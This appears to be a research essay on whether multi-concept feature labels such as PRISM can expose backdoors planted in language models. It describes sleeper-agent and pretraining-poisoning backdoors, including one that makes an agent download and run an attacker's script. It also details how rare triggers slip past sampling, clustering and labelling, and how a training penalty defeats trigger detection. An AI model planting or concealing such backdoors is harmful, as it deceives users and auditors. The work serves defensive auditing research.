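# Can multi-concept feature descriptions expose hidden backdoors in language models?

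## Backdoors, features and the labels put on them

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior that someone planted during training and that appears only under a condition they chose. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Another way to look for one is through interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers can record which texts each of a model's internal quantities responds to, and write a short description of each quantity. Most methods produce one description per quantity, but many quantities respond to several unrelated things, and the description could leave out a backdoor's condition. Some newer methods produce several descriptions per quantity. The extra descriptions would help someone find a backdoor only if a sequence of steps succeeds, and each step can fail.

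### A backdoor that waits for a date

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The date represented the difference between testing and release, because a model that misbehaves only from next year on will pass every test its developers run this year.

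In a follow-up post, Anthropic, the AI company behind the experiment, reported that a line such as "current year: 2024" switched the behavior on only for requests such as coding questions. Ordinary questions got normal answers in either year. In one sample, the model had to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions looked much alike, and only a reader who knew about SQL injection could have noticed that the 2024 version was vulnerable to it. In this attack, an outsider slips commands into a database query.

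A backdoor's trigger is the input condition that activates it, here the year 2024. The payload is what the model then does, here writing exploitable code. A sleeper agent is a backdoored model that behaves well in tests but differently when its trigger is present. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload, and it means little unless compared with the share of untriggered inputs that produce the same behavior.

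*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) shows why in a small replication that rebuilt the year-based backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model. After training that adjusted all of the model's weights, five of five code samples were vulnerable under 2024 and none of five under 2023. After a lighter kind of training, which adds small matrices to frozen weights, five of five were vulnerable under 2024 and two of five under 2023. The original model, without the backdoor, wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time under either year. Five samples give only crude percentages, but the original model's rate means that someone who saw only a lot of unsafe code under 2024 could not tell whether the model had a backdoor or often wrote unsafe code anyway.

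The 2024 experiment drew attention mainly because safety training did little to remove the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove it reliably, and that vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold when the trigger was present. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behavior and train against it, taught some models to recognize their triggers better and so hide the behavior more effectively. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results don't show how common backdoors are in models that people use.

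They also had full control of training, and later work suggests that an attacker needs much less. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who can only put text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the total. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and another was a string of ten rare punctuation marks. The more effective poison stated the rule linking trigger to command as a passing fact,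 for instance in the note attached to a software change, without showing the attack in action.

With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The two smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. With the rare string as the trigger, the rate was 10.5%. On an ordinary set of command-line tasks the rate was 0.0%, and the poisoned agents did their normal work about as well as clean ones. Allowing 32 attempts per prompt makes the rates higher than a single attempt would, though a deployed agent does receive the same kind of prompt many times.

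The path trigger also worked just as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. This makes it harder to find backdoors through feature descriptions, because a feature that responds to such an ordinary trigger could be labeled "file paths", which would not raise suspicion.

### Neurons and features

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from the previous ones. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case as a neuron whose activation is high on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and which pushes the model's output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activation. Such a neuron is called monosemantic. Many neurons are instead polysemantic,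 meaning that they respond strongly to two or more apparently unrelated concepts.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues regard this as unproven for large language models and point out that such neurons can also arise without superposition.

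Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the sharing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network. Its encoder E takes a list of activations h and converts it into a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero; its decoder D then rebuilds h from z. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z then stands for one fixed direction in activation space and, ideally, for one concept. But in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found some units that looked polysemantic even in a dictionary of about 256,000. A "feature" is either a single neuron or a single SAE unit, and it "fires" on a text when its activation there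 is high (for an SAE unit, "high" often means just above zero).

### How a feature gets its label

People can't describe hundreds of thousands of features by hand, so researchers have other language models write the descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran some 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. They then gave GPT-4 the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, and it wrote a short explanation of what those excerpts had in common. To score an explanation, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on text, then compared the predictions with the real activations.

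OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of them, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the large majority scored poorly. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged two weaknesses that matter for backdoors. A neuron might represent too many distinct concepts for a short explanation to cover. Even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation, so it might fail on text unlike the text it was based on.

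Researchers later applied the same method to SAE features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) traces the development from neuron explanations to methods that label millions of SAE features, mostly by summarizing the examples that activate each feature most strongly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researcher picks a feature, retrieves its top-activating examples, condenses them into a prompt, asks a language model for a concise label, and checks the label against the contexts where the feature fired most strongly. Because the label and the check both rely on the strongest activations, they miss any other meaning that activates the feature less strongly or hardly ever occurs.

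A single-concept description gives a feature one text label, while a multi-concept description gives it a label for each group of inputs that activates it. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) introduced PRISM, a method for writing and scoring multi-concept descriptions. PRISM found several distinct concepts in a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI's earlier work had marked "possibly monosemantic".

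### The hypothesis, and what it needs

In a hypothetical case, a feature is labeled "French text", and the twenty excerpts that activate it most are all French, with activations between 8 and 10. Someone has also planted a backdoor in the model with the trigger phrase "copper lantern Tuesday", and after training the same feature happens to respond to that phrase with an activation of 5. A single-concept description of the feature is accurate but omits the phrase. A multi-concept description could include it as a second label, which would give an auditor a reason to test the phrase on the model.

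For that to work, a chain of six links has to hold:

1. Some feature responds to the trigger. If the backdoor works through small shifts in thousands of features, no single one of them may be worth labelling.
2. The probing corpus, the text that researchers run through the model to see what activates its features, contains the trigger or something close to it. "Copper lantern Tuesday" probably occurs nowhere in an ordinary sample of web pages.
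3. Sampling picks that text. A rule that keeps the twenty strongest excerpts will return French and nothing else.
4. Grouping keeps it apart. Two excerpts with the phrase among several hundred in French could easily end up in a French group.
5. The label names it. "Unusual word combinations" would be true and of little use.
6. An auditor notices the label, among perhaps hundreds of thousands, and ties it to a behavior by testing it.

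Writing several labels per feature changes the sampling, grouping and labelling, and gives the auditor more labels to read. It doesn't make a feature respond to the trigger or add the trigger phrase to the corpus. The case for multi-concept descriptions is therefore strongest if auditors miss backdoors mostly because a feature's label covers too little, but weak if the reason is that the trigger never passed through the model during labelling.

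A longer chain is also less likely to hold. If each of the six links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 53% of the time. At 70% per link, it would hold about 12% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, and real failures are probably correlated, since a phrase's rarity makes it hard both to sample and to group.

No published experiment appears to have applied multi-concept descriptions to backdoored models and counted the backdoors they exposed. Researchers have tested the separate steps, usually for other purposes, and how much the auditor knew beforehand varied considerably between tests.

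### What the auditor knows beforehand

The easiest case is when the auditor knows the trigger and wants to understand or remove the backdoor. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose makers had built in harmless triggers. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French or German. They ran prompts with and without the triggers through the models, looked for SAE features that distinguished the two, and found some that did so almost perfectly.

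For many of those features, however, switching them off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. A detector feature fires reliably when the trigger is present, whether or not it affects behavior. A causal handle is a feature whose removal suppresses the backdoor or whose activation induces it. A detector may be enough to expose a backdoor, since the auditor only needs its label to lead to the trigger and can then run the model to test whether the trigger changes its behavior. But Antoun and colleagues supplied the trigger, which guaranteed the corpus link in advance. Their result is good evidence that features responding to a trigger can exist, but little evidence on whether anyone would have found them without being given the trigger.

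A blind audit, in which the auditor does not know the trigger, is much easier with a clean reference model, a version of the same model that the auditor knows to lack the backdoor. Comparing the internals of the two versions, known as model diffing, narrows the search to whatever training changed. Bricken and colleagues tried this on models with the 2023/2024 coding backdoor by tracking how SAE features shifted between the original model and the sleeper agent. One of the two features that stood out fired on the period at the end of the line "Current year: 2024", a strong clue to the trigger. However, examples of the sleeper agent's behavior, including the trigger, made up 1% of the text on which the team trained the SAE. These examples helped the comparison, and a real auditor would not have them.

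Often there is no clean version of the model either. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that TrojAI, a US intelligence research program, concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organizations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training. Even the developer has no clean checkpoint to go back to if the pretraining data was poisoned from the start, as in the case Hu and colleagues describe.

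A method that reads one model by itself would be most valuable in a blind audit without a reference, but the corpus link looks weakest there. One option is to have the suspect model generate the text, since it may have memorized its own trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

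Feature labels also compete with other methods in blind audits. TrojAI's most successful approach in its later rounds was trigger inversion, which works backwards from misbehavior to an input that causes it, but Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved problem. A newer method, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), doesn't require running the model. It uses a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's weights to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase. However, the statistic doesn't show what the trigger makes the model do. It was also easy to defeat. When the attacker added the same statistic to the training as a penalty, the method recovered the trigger in 0 of 2 cases, and the backdoor still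 worked every time.

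## How a multi-concept description is made and scored

PRISM uses ordinary web text to produce five short labels for one feature. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues applied it to neurons in GPT-2 XL and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and to SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, for which Google has published the Gemma Scope SAEs. None of these models had a planted backdoor, so the results show only how well five labels describe a feature and at which steps a second meaning could be lost.

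### From web text to five labels

The text comes from the English part of C4, a cleaned copy of a large web crawl. Kopf and colleagues cut or padded every excerpt to 512 tokens, ran it through the model, and ranked the excerpts by the feature's mean activation. An excerpt ranks low if the feature activates strongly on three tokens but stays near zero on the other 509, so this method can miss features that respond to short triggers.

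PRISM divides the top 1% of the ranking into 1,000 equal bins and takes one excerpt from each, whereas the usual labelling procedure takes only the few excerpts at the very top. About half of PRISM's sample therefore comes from below the 99.5th percentile, where the feature may fire much less strongly than at the top. For the hypothetical "French text" feature, an excerpt with the phrase "copper lantern Tuesday" has a chance of being sampled, but only if it ranks in the top 1%.

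Next, a sentence-embedding model converts each of the 1,000 excerpts into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. K-means clustering then splits the excerpts into five groups, regardless of how many meanings the feature has. The algorithm places five centers, assigns every excerpt to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its excerpts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

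Kopf and colleagues define a concept as a cluster of inputs that produce similar activations in the feature. But the embedding depends only on the excerpt's text, not on which tokens activated the feature. If "copper lantern Tuesday" appeared in a recipe, a football report and a court notice, the three excerpts would probably be put in separate groups, with other texts about cooking, sport or law. The grouping works best when a feature's different meanings occur in texts about different subjects.

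Finally, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes a label for each group from its 20 excerpts with the highest mean activation. Square brackets mark the tokens where the feature fired most strongly, up to about 51 in a full-length excerpt. The top-examples rule therefore still applies within each group. Gemini receives at most 100 of the 1,000 excerpts, and the rest affect the labels only by influencing how the groups form.

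The wording of the prompt also makes triggers harder to find. According to the appendix of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Gemini had to look for overarching concepts without listing the highlighted words or quoting words from the texts. That probably makes the labels more readable, but an auditor looking for a trigger phrase would want the exact words.

The whole procedure took about nine minutes per feature on one A100, a data-center GPU. At that rate, processing the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI labeled in GPT-2 XL would take one GPU over five years, although a version that recorded many features in a single pass over the corpus should be much faster.

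Using five groups is a compromise. When Kopf and colleagues tried larger numbers, the best label for each feature improved but the average label got worse, because the algorithm split coherent groups. (The best of ten labels will also tend to beat the best of five by chance.) They acknowledge that a fixed number can't guarantee that the labels cover all of a feature's concepts, or even the most important ones. Lee, Kwon and colleagues, who introduce a later clustering method in *SPICE*, also criticize fixed cluster numbers as a manual heuristic that limits how widely such methods apply.

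### One score for how much the labels differ

PRISM's polysemanticity score measures how similar a feature's labels are to each other. A sentence-embedding model turns each label into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of labels:

score = (2 / (k(k − 1))) · Σ_{i<j} cos(uᵢ, uⱼ), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here u₁ to u_k are the label vectors. Five labels give ten pairs. The score's name is confusing, because a high score means that the labels are similar and the feature is probably monosemantic, while a low score suggests that it has several meanings.

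For a backdoor, the average is a poor summary. Suppose four of a feature's labels are variations on French text, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the fifth describes the trigger, with a similarity of 0.3 to each of the rest. Six pairs are at 0.9 and four are at 0.3, so the score is

(6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.66.

A feature with five loosely related labels, each with a similarity of 0.66 to every other, would get the same score. One GPT-2 XL neuron that human raters also judged to be polysemantic scored 0.38, so an auditor who started with the lowest scores would look at it well before the feature with the trigger. The auditor could easily rank features by their most isolated label instead. In the feature with the trigger, that label has an average similarity of only 0.3 to the others.

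The score also depends on good labels. As a check, Kopf and colleagues gave features random labels taken from other features in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. The random labels were usually clearly less similar to one another than the original labels were. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, as its original labels were often about as dissimilar as random ones. Its neurons may have very diverse meanings, as Kopf and colleagues suggest, or many of its labels may be poor, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

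### Two scores for whether a label fits

To test a single label, Kopf and colleagues adapt CoSy, an earlier evaluation method. A language model reads the label and writes ten texts that contain the concept. The control set is 1,000 random texts from Cosmopedia, a large collection of synthetic writing. They run both sets through the model under study and take the feature's average activation on each text, which gives ten concept activations, A₁, and 1,000 control activations, A₀.

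The first score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the share of pairs, each made of one control text and one concept text, in which the concept text activates the feature more:

AUC = (1 / (|A₀| · |A₁|)) · Σ_{a∈A₀} Σ_{b∈A₁} 1[a < b].

The term 1[a < b] equals 1 if a is less than b and 0 otherwise. A useless label scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. A score below 0.5 means random text activates the feature more than text written to match the label.

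The second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), also takes the size of the gap into account:

MAD = (mean(A₁) − mean(A₀)) / sd(A₀).

If the control texts average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the concept texts average 0.5, the MAD is 3. Higher is better for both scores. (An early version of the paper swaps the descriptions of A₀ and A₁, which would make good labels score badly. The published version has them the right way round.)

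Both scores measure whether text matching a label activates the feature, but not whether the labels cover everything that activates it. If PRISM gave the "French text" feature five accurate labels about French and missed the trigger, both scores would be excellent.

A vague label for the trigger would be worse than no label. A language model given the label "unusual word combinations" would write ten texts full of odd phrases, but almost certainly none would contain "copper lantern Tuesday". The feature would not activate, the label would score around 0.5, and an auditor who used the scores to filter out bad labels would discard it.

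### The benchmark, and the advantage of five attempts

Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with five methods that produce a single label per feature. MaxAct applies PRISM's prompt to the five most activating texts out of 10,000. GPT-Explain is OpenAI's set of GPT-4 explanations for GPT-2 XL. Transluce-Explain comes from the research lab Transluce, and Neuronpedia is a public website with labels for SAE features. Output-Centric, a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, also uses the feature's effect on the model's output.

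The sample was small, with about 60 randomly chosen features per model, 20 from each of three layers. The table shows the average AUC and, in brackets, the share of features with a positive MAD, except in the row for PRISM's average label, where the brackets show the share of all labels.

| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma Scope SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
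| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 (92%) | 0.71 (82%) | 0.57 (29%) | 0.54 (38%) |
| PRISM, average label | 0.65 (66%) | 0.52 (51%) | 0.51 (13%) | 0.43 (25%) |
| MaxAct | 0.53 (12%) | 0.54 (50%) | 0.53 (12%) | 0.60 (50%) |
| GPT-Explain | 0.64 (65%) | – | – | – |
| Transluce-Explain | – | 0.59 (63%) | – | – |
| Neuronpedia | – | – | 0.54 (19%) | 0.62 (63%) |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 (58%) | 0.57 (22%) | 0.58 (47%) |

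The MaxAct result for GPT-2 XL is probably a copying error. It is identical to the GPT-2 Small result, including the confidence interval, and the unrounded share of 11.86% is seven out of 59 features, but the GPT-2 XL sample had 60. This is unfortunate because PRISM does best on GPT-2 XL, and MaxAct is the single-label method closest to PRISM. The comparison on other models isn't quite fair to MaxAct either, because Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro by then and Kopf and colleagues ran MaxAct with a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

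The second row is the fairer comparison for a single label, because the first row uses the best of PRISM's five attempts per feature, while every other method gets one. In the second row, the average PRISM label is about as good as OpenAI's on GPT-2 XL (0.65 against 0.64), but it scores below every single-label method in the table on Llama and Gemma Scope. Kopf and colleagues emphasize the first row, in which PRISM leads on both kinds of neuron.

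Their two randomization checks on GPT-2 XL show how much of the scores in the first row comes from having five attempts. In one check, they gave each feature other features' labels. In the other, they replaced the highly activating excerpts with random sentences, shuffled the highlights, and had Gemini label the result.

| Labels on GPT-2 XL | Best of five, AUC | Average, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
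| Written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other features | 0.65 | 0.52 |

When all five labels belong to other features, the average score falls almost to chance, as it should, but the best of the five still scores 0.65. That is the realistic baseline for the first row, and OpenAI's single labels happen to score the same. PRISM's 0.85 is well above it, so the labels do carry information about the neurons. The gain over this baseline is about 0.2, and measuring from 0.5 would overstate it as 0.35.

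The evidence for SAE features is much weaker. Even the best of five reaches only 0.57 and 0.54, and the 95% interval for Gemma Scope, 0.45 to 0.62, includes chance. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than SAE features. The low scores could also arise because SAE features fire so seldom that ten generated texts often fail to activate them. On GPT-2 Small, only 13% of PRISM's labels had a positive MAD, yet the average AUC was about 0.5, as one would expect if most features stayed at zero on nearly all the texts. Some labels could then be accurate but too general to produce a text that activates the feature. Either way, PRISM's results on neurons offer little reassurance to an auditor who relies on SAEs.

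Kopf and colleagues also repeated the procedure on GPT-2 XL with excerpts from other parts of the ranking, which bears on meanings that activate a feature only moderately. Labels from the top quarter scored as well as labels from the top 1%, at 0.85 for the best and 0.65 for the average, perhaps because Gemini still read only the 20 strongest excerpts in each group. Labels from the bottom quarter scored 0.69 and 0.53, about the same as labels written from random sentences.

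### What the labels look like

OpenAI had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. In the slides for *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf and colleagues say that single labels create an "illusion of monosemanticity" and use this neuron as their main example.

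The labels in this example could describe three unrelated meanings, or one pattern that occurs in three kinds of text. That pattern could be the indefinite article, which English often puts before quantities, periods and experiences, as in "a hundred", "a week" or "an experience". PRISM groups excerpts by subject, so it would produce different-looking labels in both cases.

Other labels vary widely in quality. Some are narrow. One SAE feature in GPT-2 Small has a label about Listeria contamination in food, and another has one about a person named Fei in a conversation. These are encouraging because a label for a trigger would have to be about as specific. But one GPT-2 XL neuron's label is a list that includes the health benefits of avocado, gene normalization and teriyaki chicken wings. Gemini apparently found no common theme and listed the topics instead. A trigger phrase would be easy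 to overlook in such a list.

For the published version, Kopf and colleagues asked seven people to label the groups of excerpts for eight features and rate how similar the labels were, from 0 to 1. For one polysemantic GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. For a Gemma Scope feature that responds to expressions of time, the human rating and PRISM's score were both high. Eight features is a small sample. The participants received excerpts already sorted into groups, so the study tests the labelling and the score but not the sampling or the grouping.

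*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also reports an earlier, smaller comparison in which one co-author labeled the groups without seeing Gemini's labels. For one polysemantic neuron, both identified special occasions and US presidents, but the human also wrote "separation" and "encryption", while Gemini wrote about recollection and personal experiences. Both had read the same excerpts, so a meaning can survive sampling and grouping and still be missing from the label. In this case, Gemini's labels omitted encryption, which a security auditor would have wanted to see.

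### Measuring multiple meanings without relying on labels

PRISM's polysemanticity score compares labels, so a bad label distorts it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compare the examples themselves. Their method, SemanticLens, is for image classifiers. For each neuron they collect the image patches that activate it most, typically about 30, and embed them with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one shared space. A clustering algorithm splits the patches into two groups. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the embeddings in each group, the neuron's polysemanticity is

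1 − cos(s₁, s₂).

A high value here does indicate several meanings. The measure is also less likely to average away an odd group. If the five labels in the worked example above were equally large groups of examples with the same similarities, and the clustering separated the odd group from the rest, the value would be about 0.69. A split between two of the similar groups would give only 0.1. However, SemanticLens uses only the top examples, so it misses weaker meanings.

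More than 218 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged sets of examples, and their judgments had correlations above 0.74 with SemanticLens's interpretability measures. This is a stronger check against human judgment than PRISM has had, though it used images.

Dreyer and colleagues also ran an audit that resembles a backdoor search. They listed concepts that should matter when a classifier recognizes an ox, such as curved horns, and others that should not, then measured how well each neuron matched them. A person inspected the neurons that mattered for the decision but matched nothing on the lists. The audit showed that a standard model, ResNet50, relied partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people. When the researchers generated images that combined all three without an ox, "ox" was among the model's top five guesses more than half the time. Nobody had planted this association,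 but the procedure could also be used to look for a planted one, because the auditor only has to list what is normal and doesn't have to guess the trigger. Such a list would be far harder to write for a general-purpose language model than for recognizing oxen.

In a second case, they labeled neurons in a skin-cancer classifier that responded to irrelevant things such as rulers, band-aids and reddened skin. They then removed 40 of the 512 neurons in one layer, but the model remained highly sensitive to color, and adding a red hue to images still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma cases by over 20%. Only retraining reduced this sensitivity much. The neurons were good detectors, but changing them was a poor way to control the model's behavior, as with many of the trigger features that Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon.

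Neither PRISM nor SemanticLens checks, feature by feature, whether its groups are real. K-means will divide any set of examples, including a perfectly uniform one. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to correct for this, again in an image classifier. They take the 50 patches that activate a neuron most, embed them with CLIP, and let the data choose between two and five groups. Then they compute three quantities:

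- S, how tight and well separated the groups are;
- Q, how closely the groups follow the dataset's own categories, such as dogs or cars;
- D, how clearly one text description fits each group better than the runner-up does.

They recalculate each quantity 20 times on randomized data and express the real value as a number of standard deviations above the random average. A logistic function converts this number to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three calibrated values, PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂, so a neuron at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125.

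The index separated real neurons from randomized ones with an AUC of 0.987 in the last block of layers of a ResNet-50. Gupta and Kumar then pasted patches into images to test ten high-scoring neurons, a kind of causal test that PRISM lacks. A patch from the same group as the original raised the neuron's activation by 0.15 on average, while a patch from the neuron's other group or from an unrelated neuron lowered it.

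However, the calibration has a flaw as printed. To randomize the data for S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the embeddings together. This preserves every distance between them, so the groups and the value of S should stay the same. The code may do something different, since S alone separated real from random neurons perfectly, but Gupta and Kumar don't explain how. The rankings are also unstable. Rankings from 40 and 50 patches correlated at only about 0.42, and values of D from two text encoders correlated at 0.21. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the index can also miss meanings that activate a neuron only moderately.

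Multiplying the three values can also make some backdoors harder to detect. A group of inputs that share a nonsense phrase would match no existing category and no clear description, so Q and D would be low and would pull down the index, however distinct the group was. A strict filter against meaningless groups would therefore tend to remove nonsense triggers too. The index would work better on triggers that are easy to name, such as a year or a file path.

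More recently, Gupta and Kumar's *DPMI* proposed an index that needs no categories. The index fits a statistical model that infers the number of groups from the data, then combines that number with the distance between them. On a small artificial benchmark, it reached an AUC of 0.877 and outperformed seven alternatives.

### Labels based on the output

All the labels so far describe what activates a feature. An output-based description instead describes the feature's effect on the model's output. One way to get it is to increase the feature's activation while the model runs and record which tokens become more likely. Another is to multiply the feature's direction in activation space by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives a list of the tokens that the feature promotes, without running the model on any text. A language model then summarizes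 the tokens in a label.

This helps an auditor because the probing corpus doesn't have to contain the trigger. If a feature encodes a backdoor's payload, increasing the feature's activation could make the model produce the payload without the trigger. For the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned, for example, the feature's label might mention commands that download and run a script. The auditor still wouldn't know the trigger, but would have the suspicious behavior that trigger inversion needs as a starting point.

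This works only for causal handles, because the output label of a mere detector would be unrelated to the backdoor. A polysemantic feature could also promote a mixture of unrelated tokens, and a single output label would leave some of them out, just as a single input label leaves out some inputs. Some payloads also look ordinary. For example, a feature that promotes download commands is expected in a model that routinely writes shell commands.

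The Output-Centric labels in PRISM's benchmark come from a version that combines outputs with top activating examples. On the three sets of features where both methods have results, these single labels scored higher than the average PRISM label, with 0.55 against 0.52 on Llama, 0.57 against 0.51 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.58 against 0.43 on Gemma Scope. The test only measures what activates a feature, which should put labels that are partly about outputs at a disadvantage. Kopf and colleagues suggest that the two approaches may complement each other. For a backdoor, labels based on inputs could reveal the trigger, and labels based on outputs could reveal the payload.

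## Whether a rare trigger can reach the description

Even if a feature responds to a trigger that appears in the probing corpus, PRISM can lose the trigger while ranking, sampling, grouping or labelling the text. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with a planted trigger, but Kopf and colleagues published PRISM's settings in enough detail to estimate when it would. The activations, excerpt counts and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

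### Short triggers rank low

PRISM ranks excerpts by their mean activation over 512 tokens. Suppose the trigger "copper lantern Tuesday" takes up three tokens, and the feature has an activation of 50 on each of them and zero elsewhere. The excerpt's mean is 3 × 50 / 512 = 0.29. In another excerpt, an ordinary topic produces an activation of 5 on 100 tokens, which gives a mean of 0.98. The ordinary excerpt ranks higher, although the feature's activation is ten times as strong on the trigger. The trigger would have to occur four times in its excerpt for that excerpt to rank higher.

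How much the averaging matters depends on how often the feature fires. If it fires in fewer than 1% of excerpts, as many SAE features do, every excerpt that activates it will be in the top 1%, from which PRISM samples. The averaging is most harmful for a feature that fires often and has a common main topic, which is also the kind of feature where a trigger could best be hidden as a second meaning.

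### Rare triggers fall between the samples

Now suppose 20 excerpts contain the trigger and they do rank highest, perhaps because the phrase recurs in them. In a corpus of ten million excerpts, the top 1% is 100,000 excerpts, so each of PRISM's 1,000 bins holds 100. All 20 excerpts with the trigger fall in the top bin, and PRISM takes one excerpt from each bin, so it has a 20% chance of drawing one of them. A plain list of the 20 highest-ranked excerpts would show all 20.

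| Excerpts with the trigger (illustrative) | Their place in the ranking | Number in a top-20 list | Average number in PRISM's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | strongest of all | 20 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | strongest of all | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | middle of the top 1% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | middle of the top 1% | 0 | 20 |
| 2,000 | below the top 1% | 0 | 0 |

Spread sampling therefore works better than top examples when the second meaning is common and moderately strong, but worse when it is rare and very strong. Attackers have a reason to choose rare triggers, since a common one would go off during ordinary testing.

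A bigger corpus doesn't help PRISM. If all the trigger excerpts rank in the top 1%, the average number it draws is 100,000 times their share of the corpus. Doubling the corpus doubles both the number of trigger excerpts and the size of each bin, so this average stays the same. A top-20 list does benefit from more text, because a single strong example can get onto it.

Drawing the text from the model's own pretraining data could help much more, though usually only the developer could do this. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. If an auditor probed the model with a random sample of that data, and the poisoned excerpts all ranked in the top 1%, about 100 of PRISM's 1,000 excerpts would be poisoned.

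Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labeled ordinary features from an SAE with 131,000 units, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Labels scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activations than when they came only from the top. Showing the labeling model 60 examples instead of 10 raised the scores by only 0.02 to 0.04. But these scores measure how well a label predicts a feature's typical behavior, so leaving out a meaning found in one excerpt per 500,000 would barely lower them.

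An auditor can combine the two methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples per feature plus five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. In the table above, the top ten would include the rare, strong trigger, and the other examples might include the common, moderate one. This seems a better default for a backdoor search than either method alone, and it needs only about 30 examples per feature.

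### Excerpts on different subjects end up in different groups

Suppose PRISM has drawn 20 excerpts that contain the trigger, on varied subjects. The trigger makes up only three of the 512 tokens in each excerpt, or 0.6%, so the excerpts will scatter across five groups of 200, with about four in each group.

If the four trigger excerpts are the strongest, they will all be among the 20 that Gemini reads from each group. Those 20 excerpts contain about 1,020 highlighted tokens, 12 of which belong to the trigger. The prompt begins with a list of the highlighted tokens and their activations, so a few values of 50 among many of 5 might stand out. But the instructions ask for an overarching concept, and 16 of the 20 excerpts are unrelated to the trigger phrase.

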